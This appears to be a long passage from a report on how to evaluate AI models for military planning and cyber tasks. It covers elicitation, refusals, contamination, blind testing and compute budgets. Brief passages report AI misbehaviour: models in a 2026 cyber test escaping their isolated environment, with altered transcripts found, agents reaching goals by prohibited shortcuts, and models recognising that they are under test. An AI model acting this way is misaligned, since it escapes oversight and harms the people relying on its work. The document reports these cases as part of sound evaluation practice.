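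An agent usually works in an isolated environment, a computer or network sealed off from everything else. The evaluator should save a copy of the environment's starting state, including all files and software. Otherwise a routine update could remove the flaw that a cyber task depends on, and every later model would fail. The evaluator should also record whether the agent had internet access, and check the isolation before each run to avoid a repeat of the July incident at AISI.

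Evaluators should record the limits on tokens, time, steps and answer length, because a model that hits a limit can appear unable to do the task. If a second team doesn't know that the first stopped every run after an hour, it may let the model run longer and report progress that comes only from the extra time.

The scorer includes the rubric, the judge, the judge's prompt and the rule for combining results, so naming the judge isn't enough. A softer version of the scoring rules lowered GPT-5.6's agreement with MA-Bench's planners from 78 to 73 per cent. The rule for combining results can matter even more. The three briefs on the river crossing met 10, 14 and 12 requirements, so the score is 12 if the team reports the average and 14 if it reports the best.

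Logs show how each result was produced. The International Network recommends keeping every input and output of both the model under test and the judge, along with the settings and the exact version of the code. It also recommends labelling each run by purpose. Without labels, someone could later average practice runs into the final score.

Logs can also show differences that don't appear in scores. MA-Bench included two variants of GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues treat as two ways of serving one model. They scored almost the same, 0.460 and 0.452, but their briefs differed in length, which would matter to a headquarters with a strict page limit. Luna's briefs were about 640 words longer on average, and 17 of its 30 exceeded the word limit, while none of Sol's did.

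### How MA-Bench ties a score to its files

MA-Bench is a good example of keeping the test materials fixed. Its planners gave each rubric a version number and froze it before the evaluation, so that every model faced the same requirements. They also fixed the weights and the judge in advance. During preparation they had restored one item, reworded five and corrected the thirteen items with reversed wording. If they had made these changes halfway through the grading, some models would have had a different test from others.

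The harness uses hashes to check that the files have not changed. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing a single comma in the engineer's note would give it a completely different hash. Before MA-Bench's grading program makes its first request to the judge, it calculates each document's hash, compares it with a stored list, and then writes the hashes to the log of the run. The comparison detects any edited or outdated document before anyone has spent money on grading.

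Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also published the packets, rubrics, prompts, scoring code, briefs and verdicts, so readers can settle questions that the paper leaves open. For example, the paper gives the number of graded briefs as 1,020 in one place and 1,050 in another. The difference of 30 equals the number of briefs most models wrote in the main comparison, and readers can trace it by counting the released files.

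An evaluator can hash the files of an open-weight model to check that the model has not changed, but cannot do this for a closed model because the developer keeps the files. For a closed model, the evaluator has to rely on the version name and date, and may be unable to repeat the test once the developer withdraws that version. The saved answers are then the only evidence that another team can still examine.

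### Should every model get the same prompt?

Suppose the team with the river crossing writes its prompt while trying out model A. With that prompt, A meets 12 of the 20 requirements and B meets 9. The team then looks for the best prompt for each model, and A meets 13 while B meets 15. The original comparison used the same prompt for both models, but that prompt suited A better.

Elicitation is the search for prompts, tools and settings under which a model shows its full ability. Evaluators may ask the model to break a task into steps, let it run code, or have several copies criticise each other's work. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which these techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. An evaluator who skips elicitation can therefore seriously underestimate what a model can do.

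The main US guidance on these questions, NIST AI 800-2, is still a draft. It covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. NIST invited comments on it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December. The draft's principles for designing a test include comparability between models and performance optimisation, NIST's term for elicitation, but an evaluator can't always achieve both, as the two prompts for the river crossing show.

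The International Network, which built on the NIST draft, resolves much of the conflict by separating how a model produces an answer from how a grader scores it. Scoring must always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model, so that the scores are comparable. Prompts and settings can vary between models if the purpose is to find out what each model can do, but should stay the same if it is to learn how models respond to a particular prompt.

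This seems right, but it leaves open how much tuning each model should get. A team that spends two weeks on model A and an afternoon on model B will partly measure the difference in its own effort. It can reduce the problem by setting the same limit for every model in advance, either on the number of changes it tries or the hours it spends. Even then, a team that has used one company's models for years will probably get better results from them.

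The choice also depends on who will use the result. Officers who type ordinary requests into a portal need to know how a model does with a plain prompt, and a score reached after weeks of expert tuning would lead them to expect too much. A specialist unit that builds its own planning agent will do that tuning anyway, and so will a capable opponent. Where the budget allows, an evaluator can publish one score with a common prompt and another after tuning. The difference indicates how much skilled use matters.

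Both documents concentrate on automated tests, and the network's guidance leaves problems specific to agents to other publications. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that guidance on agents would come next. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* shows that participants from ten countries have already tried out methods together, and that the third exercise dealt with agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a separate draft for comment in November, on studies of how much AI helps people. An evaluator who cites any of this guidance should give its date and version, as with a rubric.

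### Tuning on practice tasks

An evaluator who tunes a prompt on the tasks that produce the final score will overstate the model's ability, even without meaning to. Suppose the team writes 20 prompts that would each average 60 per cent over many runs. If chance gives the measured scores a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the 20 will on average score about 69 per cent. The team would choose that prompt and report 69, but it would score about 60 on new tasks.

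The International Network therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three groups that don't overlap. The evaluator uses two to five tasks to see how the model behaves, 70 to 80 per cent to compare prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. Nobody should look at that last group during tuning. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb because the number of tasks in each group matters more.

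The percentages would work badly for military planning. MA-Bench has 1,257 scored items but only ten scenarios, and all the items in a scenario depend on the same packet. An evaluator who tuned a prompt on half of a scenario's items would learn what the packet contains, so each scenario has to go entirely into one group. Following the percentages would leave two or three scenarios for the final score and roughly double its margin of error. It would be better to write a few extra packets for practice. A team with its own unpublished packets could also practise on MA-Bench's, since anyone can download them.

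The team with the river crossing packet could write two more, one about an airfield and one about a port, and record what it tried on them.

| Change | Reason | Practice score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point | 52% | |
| Ask the model to read every document before writing | Two briefs ignored the last documents | 57% | Keep |
| Raise reasoning effort from medium to high | To see whether more reasoning helps | 57% | Drop, because it only adds cost |
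| Put the documents before the instructions | Some briefs left out required sections | 61% | Keep |
| Tell the model to compare vehicle weights with bridge limits | Briefs missed an overloaded bridge | 66% | Drop, because it gives away an answer |

The last change produces the highest score, but the team should reject it because the rubric tests whether the model notices the problem with the bridge by itself. A prompt that points to bridges would make the item much easier on the real task too, while general advice about reading the documents would not.

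The record should include the changes that failed. Researchers at UK AISI report negative as well as positive results to each other, partly so that colleagues don't repeat the same work. The full list also shows outside readers how much tuning the team did. A score tuned over three attempts is a different kind of evidence from one tuned over three hundred, even if the final prompts look alike.

### How should refusals count?

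A refusal can come from the model itself or from a separate filter that the provider runs on its output. In MA-Bench, such a filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs in mid-sentence, without a message. An evaluator who had saved only the text could easily have mistaken this for a lost connection or a model that had run out of tokens.

With these nine briefs included, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues scored the model 0.428, which ranked it eleventh of the twenty. Without them it scores 0.510, which would rank it fourth, but that score covers only the nine scenarios on which the model completed a brief, while the other models' scores cover all ten. If the missing scenario was harder than average, leaving it out raises the score. To compare the model with Claude Opus 5 properly, an evaluator should calculate both models' scores on the same nine scenarios.

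Refusals should count as failures when an evaluation measures what users will get from a product, as long as the evaluator tests the product with the same filters users will have.

Refusals should not count as failures when the question is what the model can do. Someone estimating what an opponent could achieve with an open-weight model has to assume that the opponent will remove the safeguards. The best solution is to test a version with the safeguards switched off, if the developer will provide one. Leaving refusals out of the score is worse, because a model that refused the hardest tasks would look more capable than it is.

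Some readers of a public evaluation want to know how a model performs as it is, and others want to know how well it plans when it doesn't refuse. The evaluation should therefore normally give the refusal rate and two scores, one counting refusals as zero and one excluding them. Suppose model X completes all ten of its attempts at the river crossing and averages 55 per cent. Model Y refuses two and averages 62.5 per cent on the other eight, or 50 per cent if the refusals score zero. X is the better choice for a headquarters that has to use the models as they are. Y is probably the more capable planner, and a headquarters that can negotiate different filters with the developer might prefer it.

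Partial refusals are harder to detect than full ones. A model may write most of a brief but leave out the section on enemy targets, and a grader following the rubric will mark this as an ordinary omission. The International Network suggests searching the outputs for typical refusal phrases and reading a sample by hand, but accepts that no robust method exists for avoiding unintended refusals. Evaluators can often reduce these refusals by rewording the prompt. Rewording is a form of elicitation, so the new wording belongs in the record, along with whether safeguards were on or off.

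### Is the public model the one on the military network?

Most outside evaluators can test only the public version of a model. The version on a military network may have the same name but different filters, tools or standing instructions. It may also be older, because new releases need approval before going onto the network. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's product went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work. Security testing can establish that a product protects data, but not that it plans as well as the public version.

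Armed forces may also change a model themselves. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) describes a hypothetical department that trains an existing model further on its own documents and repeats this every six months. The department's testers can see the data used for this extra training, but not the original training data. An outside evaluator would usually see neither. AISI lists extra training for a particular field, new tools and the ability to read longer documents among the changes that call for new tests.

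An evaluator should therefore state which version it tested, through which service and on what date, and should not present the score as a measurement of the military version. The operator of the military network can check how well the result applies to its own version by running a few of the public scenarios on it, with the same prompt and limits, and comparing the scores. No classified information would have to leave the network, since the scenarios are fictional and the operator needs to release only the difference in scores.

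If the public evaluation used GPT-5.6 as its judge and the military network doesn't have that model, the operator will need a different judge. In MA-Bench, changing the judge moved one model's score from 0.53 to 0.64. The operator can remove this effect by having its own judge regrade the published briefs as well. Any large difference that remains between the two sets of briefs then comes from the models or the systems around them.

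Even a close match would apply only to the model's answers to those scenarios. AISI describes the question of how to evaluate a whole system, with its data feeds and users, as still open.

### Finding faults in the test itself

The first results of a new evaluation often contain errors unrelated to the models. For example, if the engineer's note on the river crossing fails to load, every model will miss the problem with the bridge, and the average score will look like evidence that models combine documents poorly. A small trial run to check that the model received all ten documents would catch this with little effort. The International Network advises alternating small runs for debugging with larger ones for checking until the harness works, and only then starting the full evaluation.

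Some patterns in the results suggest that a task or its setup is broken. If every model fails an item that people find easy, the answer key may be wrong or a necessary document may be missing. If weak models pass and strong ones fail, the rubric may be penalising a correct answer that its writers didn't think of. If scores are far below those the developer has published, the provider may be running a damaged or badly configured copy of the model.

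Faulty answer keys can distort some measurements more than others. Researchers at Princeton University asked agents how confident they were and compared this with how often they succeeded. In a test based on customer service, some answer keys were wrong, so an agent that was correct and confident appeared overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified keys, almost every agent was better at predicting its own success. An intelligence service that wants to know when to trust a model's stated confidence would have been misled by the original tasks.

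Scoring programs can fail too. MA-Bench's judge lists only the requirements a brief fails, so an incomplete response could raise the brief's score. If a brief on the river crossing failed 8 of the 20 requirements but the judge's response broke off after listing three, the program would credit the brief with 17 instead of 12. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues guard against this by rejecting responses in the wrong format and asking the judge again. They report that the shortest response they accepted listed 13 items, so no brief got a high score because of an almost empty list.

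Many faults show up only in the transcript, the full record of what the model received, wrote and did. For example, if an agent's map tool returns an error, the agent may continue with a route from memory. The final plan will look like the work of a model that can't read maps, although the model never received a map. Evaluators should sort such failures by cause, because a misread map counts as a result, but a failed tool means they have to repair the harness and run the task again.

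Agents sometimes reach a goal by prohibited shortcuts, so evaluators need to check the transcripts of successes as well as failures. The Princeton researchers had a model compare each transcript with a list of constraints and quote the evidence for any violation. In the customer-service test, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores did not reflect. A military evaluator could use the same method to check whether a logistics agent delivered fuel on time by using trucks that another unit had reserved.

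Transcripts may include remarks showing that a model has recognised that it is being tested, which matters because it might behave differently in real use. The International Network asks evaluators to report such remarks, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, so a practical approach is to read every transcript with a surprising result and a random sample of the others, then use a model to search those left unread. People should first label some transcripts themselves and see whether the model finds the same problems, as planners checked MA-Bench's judge.

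Evaluators are more likely to look for a fault when a result surprises them. If a favourite model does badly, they may spend days reading its transcripts and find a broken tool, but not notice that the same tool is failing for another model. After they fix a fault, they should rerun every model it could have affected. The repaired test needs a new version number, and the old results should stay in the record with a note of what was wrong.

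## How can tasks be kept unseen and still be open to scrutiny?

If the river-crossing rubric was in a model's training data, the model could name the bridge as a problem without comparing the engineer's note with the vehicle list. Its brief would look the same as one from a model that had done the analysis. The presence of test material, or close copies of it, in training data is called contamination. Evaluators usually guard against it with held-out tasks, which they keep away from developers and out of public data. However, this also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the tasks.

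### How test material reaches a model

Publication is the simplest way for tasks to reach a model. Developers train models on text from much of the web, so a packet that the team posts today may be in the training data of next year's models. People also translate tasks, discuss the answers and store them in other collections, which spreads them further. Developers can filter out exact copies of a known test, but reworded ones often get through. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4.

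A secret test can still be contaminated if its source is public. Suppose the team had adapted the river crossing from an exercise that a staff college journal had published with its solution. Hiding the packet wouldn't help, since the article may be in the model's training data. Angulo and colleagues argue that holding tasks out prevents only direct exposure to them. The training data may still include the source material, the outcome of the events, or so many similar questions that the model can answer without the intended reasoning.

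Running the evaluation can also expose the tasks. When an evaluator tests a closed model through its developer's service, the developer's servers receive every prompt in plain text. The developer can promise not to store the prompts or train on them, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evaluator has to trust this promise and that prompts can also leak by accident.

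An evaluator who uses a closed model as a judge gives the model's developer the answers as well. MA-Bench sent its rubrics to judges made by OpenAI, Google and, for six of the ten scenarios, Anthropic. All three companies also had models in the test.

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) notes that agents with web search can also find the answers during a run, in public copies of a benchmark. Cutting off the internet usually prevents this, but not always. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a cyber benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and into outside systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key, and the investigators found altered transcripts. Evaluators who test strong cyber agents therefore need to monitor the environment's boundary from outside as well as read the transcripts.

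### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified tests programming rather than military work, but its decline is unusually well documented. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 real software faults from open-source projects, and developers soon quoted scores on it when they launched new models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting these scores, and it advised other developers to do the same.

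Both the faults and the human repairs were on the public web. To find out what models had memorised, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human repair or exact details of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the scoring program required a setting called "edit_only" that was not in the task description. The model's written reasoning included information about the setting from a later version of the software.

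These findings show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores. The effect can be large. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) reports that the accuracy of some models fell by up to 13 per cent on new school mathematics problems that researchers wrote to match a popular public set.

The benchmark also contained many errors. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that an older model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent, or about 82 problems. The most common fault was that the scoring program rejected correct repairs that didn't match one particular solution. A model that solved all the other problems in the 500-problem benchmark would score about 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. To score much higher than 84 per cent, a model would have had to guess or remember requirements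 that the task left out.

Three experts had checked every problem before release, so a single review is not enough. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which coding tests people use, but its evidence also counts against its own models. Outsiders can check that evidence because the problems are public.

Contamination is hard to detect afterwards without such direct evidence. One method is to reword the questions and see whether the score drops, but a model that has seen the test may still pass this check. *CleanScore* (2026) reports that rewording misses between about half and all of the effect of contamination, because much of what a model gains from seeing a question also helps it with a reworded version.

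### What each remedy costs

It is therefore better to prevent contamination than to rely on finding it later. Different remedies address different routes of contamination, so evaluators will usually need to combine several.

| Remedy | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Newly written fictional scenarios | They lose their protection on release, or earlier if prompts leak | A lot of experts' time |
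| Private test set with a public sample | Developers can learn from repeated scores | Outsiders can't check the private part |
| Tasks generated from a template | Models can learn the template | Less variety than in real work |
| Events after the training cutoff | An agent can look up the outcome | Tasks expire as new models appear |
| Rotation between rounds | Tasks can leak during a round | New tasks for every round, and harder comparisons between rounds |
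| Running models inside the evaluator's own secure system | Answers may be left in the test environment | Hardware, and developers' reluctance to hand over closed models |

New fictional scenarios suit planning best. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues wrote all of MA-Bench's packets from scratch, partly because real ones are too sensitive to use. The models already knew the US doctrine behind the packets, but this was intentional, since human planners know it too. The drawback is that new scenarios take a long time to produce. A planning team needs a week or more to write one brief, and each scenario also needs a packet and a rubric of around a hundred items.

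Tasks based on historical battles take less work to prepare because the documents already exist, but many of these battles are in the models' training data. WARBENCH removed the names from its real conflicts, though a model may still identify a campaign from the terrain and the forces. An evaluator can ask the model to name the battle after it has written its plan. A stronger check is to change an important fact so that the historical commander's decision would be a mistake. A model that still recommends that decision is probably relying on memory.

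Templates automate this kind of change. A program could vary the bridge's limit, the vehicles' weight and the deadline. If it raises the limit from 40 to 70 tonnes, the 60-tonne tanks can cross, and a model that still warns about the bridge is repeating a learned pattern instead of using the documents. Angulo and colleagues advise evaluators to choose such changes before scoring and to report results for both the original and the altered tasks. Templates work well for supply plans because a program can recalculate the right answer, but in a planning packet, one changed fact may affect dozens of rubric items, and an expert has to check them all.

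Events after the training cutoff are ideal for forecasting tests, but less useful for a planning test that has to last several rounds. The evaluator also usually has to rely on the developer's statement of when the cutoff was.

A private test set can become less reliable even if nobody sees the tasks. If a developer submits many versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best, the choice partly fits the model to the test. Cruz and Aji report that one developer tried up to 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before releasing one. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), which concerns medical images, recommends limiting how often developers can submit.

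Evaluators can also set conditions for the services they test. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) requires a service to agree not to train on the private tasks or keep them longer than the test requires. If the service can't give an adequate guarantee, the evaluators should not run the private set. This would be a sensible rule for defence tasks, though evaluators would still have to trust the service to keep its word.

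### Testing a closed model without revealing the tasks

An evaluator can download an open-weight model and test it on a private computer, so no prompt reaches the developer. Developers of closed models seldom allow this, because anyone with a copy of the model's files could run it without paying or remove its safeguards.

Trask and colleagues tested a way around the problem that uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The developer and the evaluator each request a signed hash of the enclave's software and check that it matches the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted tasks, and neither can access what the other sent. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

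In the pilot, evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and on private prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute. The encryption should add less than 5 per cent to the computing time, and legal agreements and code review were a bigger burden.

The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent, because they couldn't inspect all of its code, the enclave ran in Google's cloud, and a Google service checked the enclave's signature. Half of the researchers work for Google. The model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models would need many linked machines. The method is promising for defence tests, but evaluators can't use it on a frontier model until there is a larger version, and they should ask for someone other than the developer to verify the enclave.

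### NIST's tests on blind data

A neutral body can also hold the tasks and test everyone's models. In July 2026, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. Its road map (NIST, 2026) divides participants into data providers and model providers. A data provider submits an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models perform that task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data.

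Any model can enter if it works with NIST's programming interface and meets the evaluation rules, according to NIST's *FAQs*. Participants must also accept a participation agreement. NIST tests the models in order of arrival and publishes the scores with each model's name and a measure of uncertainty. It protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

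NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all of which involve analysing images.

| Subject | What the model has to do | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons | Judge whether a chart shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 |
| Human genomes | Judge whether software has identified a set of genetic variants correctly | 10,000 |
| Public safety | Judge whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 |

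None of these is a defence staff task. Recognising an emergency on video is somewhat like military surveillance, but the programme does not yet test planning, intelligence reports or logistics.

AITE launched with results for only one example model. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives that model an average error rate of 0.56 on the sealed genome test, which is worse than the rate of about 0.5 expected from tossing a coin.

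A defence organisation could offer NIST an unclassified planning packet as a data provider. But NIST is accepting very few new tests in the first phase and will favour those that are easy to add. A planning brief would be harder to add than the first three tests, because it needs a rubric and a judge, while they can be scored automatically against labels.

### Secret tasks hide errors and released tasks wear out

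Faulty questions in a test can change which model seems better. Cruz and Aji describe a corrected version of a well-known mathematics benchmark. On the original, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Llama model made the same number of errors, but after researchers removed the faulty questions, Llama made eight times as many as Claude. The researchers could make this correction because the questions were public.

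Outsiders depend on the owner of a hidden benchmark to find such errors and to disclose who else has an interest in the test. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a hidden mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for its creation, but Epoch disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced its own results on it. Epoch later corrected some questions after an internal review found errors.

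MA-Bench instead published everything, so outsiders can find flaws they couldn't have seen in a sealed test, such as the Tier 3 item that closely repeats its packet. But any model trained after October 2026 may have read all ten packets and their rubrics. If such a model scores 80 per cent, readers won't know how much of the improvement comes from better planning. MA-Bench will remain useful for checking methods and practising, but later rounds need new packets.

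Some benchmarks make only part of their material public. Agents Last Exam's *Reference (Ground-Truth) Data*, for example, is available only to people who accept its terms and receive manual approval. A planning benchmark could similarly publish its packets and restrict its rubrics. This would let outsiders judge whether the scenarios are realistic, but not whether the scoring is fair.

### A workable compromise

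Cruz and Aji propose to run evaluations like a school exam. The organisers announce the rules, seal the tasks and require developers to commit to one version of each model before the test. They then run every model in the same harness and publish all the tasks afterwards. The tasks stay secret until the test is over and are then fully open to scrutiny, but every round needs a completely new set. A team whose scenarios each take weeks to write probably can't produce one each time.

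A defence evaluator could release the tasks more slowly. Suppose the university team has written twelve scenarios. It picks two at random and publishes them in full, with their rubrics and some graded briefs, so that outsiders can judge the quality of the work. The other ten stay sealed. After each round, the team publishes three of the ten and writes three new ones to replace them. Outsiders could then check three of the scenarios behind each result soon after it appears, and all ten within four rounds if the team always publishes the oldest first.

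Planners from outside the team, with no stake in the models under test, should audit the sealed scenarios before the first round. They should work through each packet before seeing the rubric, since people who already know the expected answer are less likely to notice that another is equally good. The team should publish how many errors the auditors found. A second audit after the round could focus on items that every model failed. OpenAI found many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reviewing problems that one of its own models often failed.

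Before the round, the team also publishes a hash of each sealed scenario, including its rubric and weights. When the team releases a scenario, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the scenario wasn't changed after the team saw the results. Cruz and Aji suggest one hash for the whole encrypted set, but with separate hashes the team can release one scenario for checking without revealing the rest. If the team corrects an error during the round, the scenario needs a new hash as well as a new version number.

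A hash proves that the files are unchanged, but not that the rubric is sound or that nobody leaked it. The team still needs the audit and a record of who has had access.

The published scenarios can also help reveal contamination. If later models improve by 20 points on the two published scenarios but by only 5 on the sealed ones, they have probably learned from the published material. But with only two published scenarios, a small difference could easily be due to chance. The team should also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file it publishes. Developers can search for the string and remove the files from their training data, although they are not obliged to.

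Each published score should come with a statement of which contamination routes the team has blocked. Angulo and colleagues provide a form for this and accept "unknown" as an answer, because an outsider can't inspect a closed model's training data. Such statements are rare, and none of the 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports in their audit covered all the routes.

### What classification adds

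Classification protects the tasks better than a university could. The law limits who may read them, and the evaluator can run a model on an isolated network if the developer supplies a copy. A classified test can also use real plans, intelligence and weapons performance data, which fictional packets can only imitate.

Classifying a task doesn't guarantee that the model hasn't seen similar material. A classified packet based on a famous battle or a published exercise has the same weakness as an unclassified one. Classification also doesn't make the answer key correct, and it reduces the number of people who can check the key. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified and still missed many errors, so a small cleared team could easily miss some too.

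US Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of frontier models. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outside party can catch mistakes.

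Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as assessors. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers. They would be less independent of the government, because they depend on its contracts, many of them with the Defense Department. Even so, they could audit a sealed set of classified tasks, and the agency could publish the hashes and the number of errors found without revealing the tasks.

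## How much computing and money should each model be given?

Even on a task that no model has seen, the score depends on how much computing the evaluator allows. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model tested could complete the cyber range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have reported that none of the models could complete it.

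AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. The estimate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the token budget to interpret either one. The budget also affects how fast AI seems to improve, since the trend for models released over the past year is about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget.

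### Cyber agents can use very large budgets

On AISI's two ranges, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same amount. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59 per cent from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps to about 16 on The Last Ones, or just under two more steps per doubling. Each further gain costs more, as the next two steps would take another 100 million tokens.

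Later results are more mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, two of five models stopped improving on The Last Ones before they had used 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its skill, while Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

Larger budgets also help models on shorter cyber tasks. AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private tasks with much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that recent models can use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than standard ones well. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after passing 10 million tokens. Older models gained less, so testing with a small budget underestimates new models more than old ones. AISI warns that the samples were too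 small to give precise success rates and that the finding may not extend beyond cyber tasks.

### More reasoning hardly changed the planning briefs

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran five models on MA-Bench at three levels of reasoning effort, with these weighted scores.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.451 | 0.460 | 0.469 |
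| GPT-5.4 | 0.391 | 0.370 | 0.415 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.338 | 0.393 | 0.417 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.367 | 0.371 | 0.362 |

No model's score changed by more than 0.08 between low and high reasoning effort, and the changes had no consistent direction. GPT-6 Astra got its best score at medium effort, where GPT-5.4 got its worst. Yet GPT-5.4 used about 110 times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low.

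These results don't contradict the cyber results, because MA-Bench tested a much smaller increase in tokens. GPT-5.4's reasoning grew from 67 tokens to 7,467, while the budget on the cyber range grew by 90 million tokens. The models in MA-Bench also wrote each brief in a single response instead of working as agents. MA-Bench therefore shows that thinking for longer before a single answer adds little, but not what a planning agent could do with 10 million tokens.

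Reasoning effort can matter more when a model works as an agent. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of 161 general agent tasks, raising the effort from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 32.3 to 55.9 per cent, but GPT-5.4's only from 57.8 to 60.2 per cent.

### What kind of task rewards a larger budget?

AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes. An agent that tries a stolen password learns immediately whether it works. A model that has left the bridge out of its brief on the river crossing gets no such signal, and may keep revising the brief for hours without noticing the omission.

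Results on medical advice, which graders also score against expert rubrics, fit this explanation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points on the medical benchmark HealthBench. Splitting the same budget between ten separate attempts and counting the best one raised the success rate from 50 to 78 per cent. But the scorer needed the rubric to find the best attempt, and a commander choosing between ten briefs would not have one. Models that kept revising a single answer often reached a good version and then made it worse.

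The benefit of extra spending also varies within cyber operations. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared hacking challenges with investigations of a recorded intrusion. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 spend more than $0.80 per task raised its score by 18.8 points on the hacking challenges, but by only 2.6 on the investigations. Doubling another model's limit on the investigations, from $2.10 to $4.20 per question, added 0.9 points. Agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had missed the important evidence. However, the investigations are public and old, and some models could answer about half of the questions without seeing any data, so memory may partly explain why extra spending helped so little.

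Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI found that the number an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to billions for a week's work. A planning team needs a week or more to write a mission analysis brief, while the models in MA-Bench wrote one with a few thousand tokens. AISI has tested the relationship only on cyber and software tasks, so it may not hold for planning, but it is a good reason to try a planning agent with a large token budget before concluding that more computing doesn't help.

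### Equal tokens, equal money or equal time?

Suppose the team with the river crossing tests two agents on a set of supply problems. Model A costs $10 per million tokens and uses 10 million an hour. Model B costs $2 per million and uses 2 million an hour. Their scores depend on the budget as follows.

| Tokens | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 46% | 38% |
| 10 million | 60% | 52% |
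| 50 million | 74% | 66% |

Model A is 8 points ahead at every token budget. The ranking changes when the team gives both models the same amount of money.

| Limit for each model | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 60% | 52% | A |
| $100 | 60% | 66% | B |
| One hour | 60% | 38% | A |

Model A's result is the same in all three comparisons because it uses 10 million tokens in an hour, at a cost of $100. Model B can use 50 million tokens for $100, which is enough to overtake A, but only 2 million in an hour.

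The rankings of real models can also depend on whether economy is measured in tokens or dollars. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) looked for models that no other model beat on both accuracy and economy. Claude Opus 4.1 qualified on three of eight benchmarks when measured in tokens, but on only one when measured in dollars. A model with a low price per token can also cost more per success. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a test of robot control, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of three Anthropic models but cost $93.30 per success, against $11.20 for Claude Fable 5.1. Sonnet 5 succeeded less often and took about four times as many turns.

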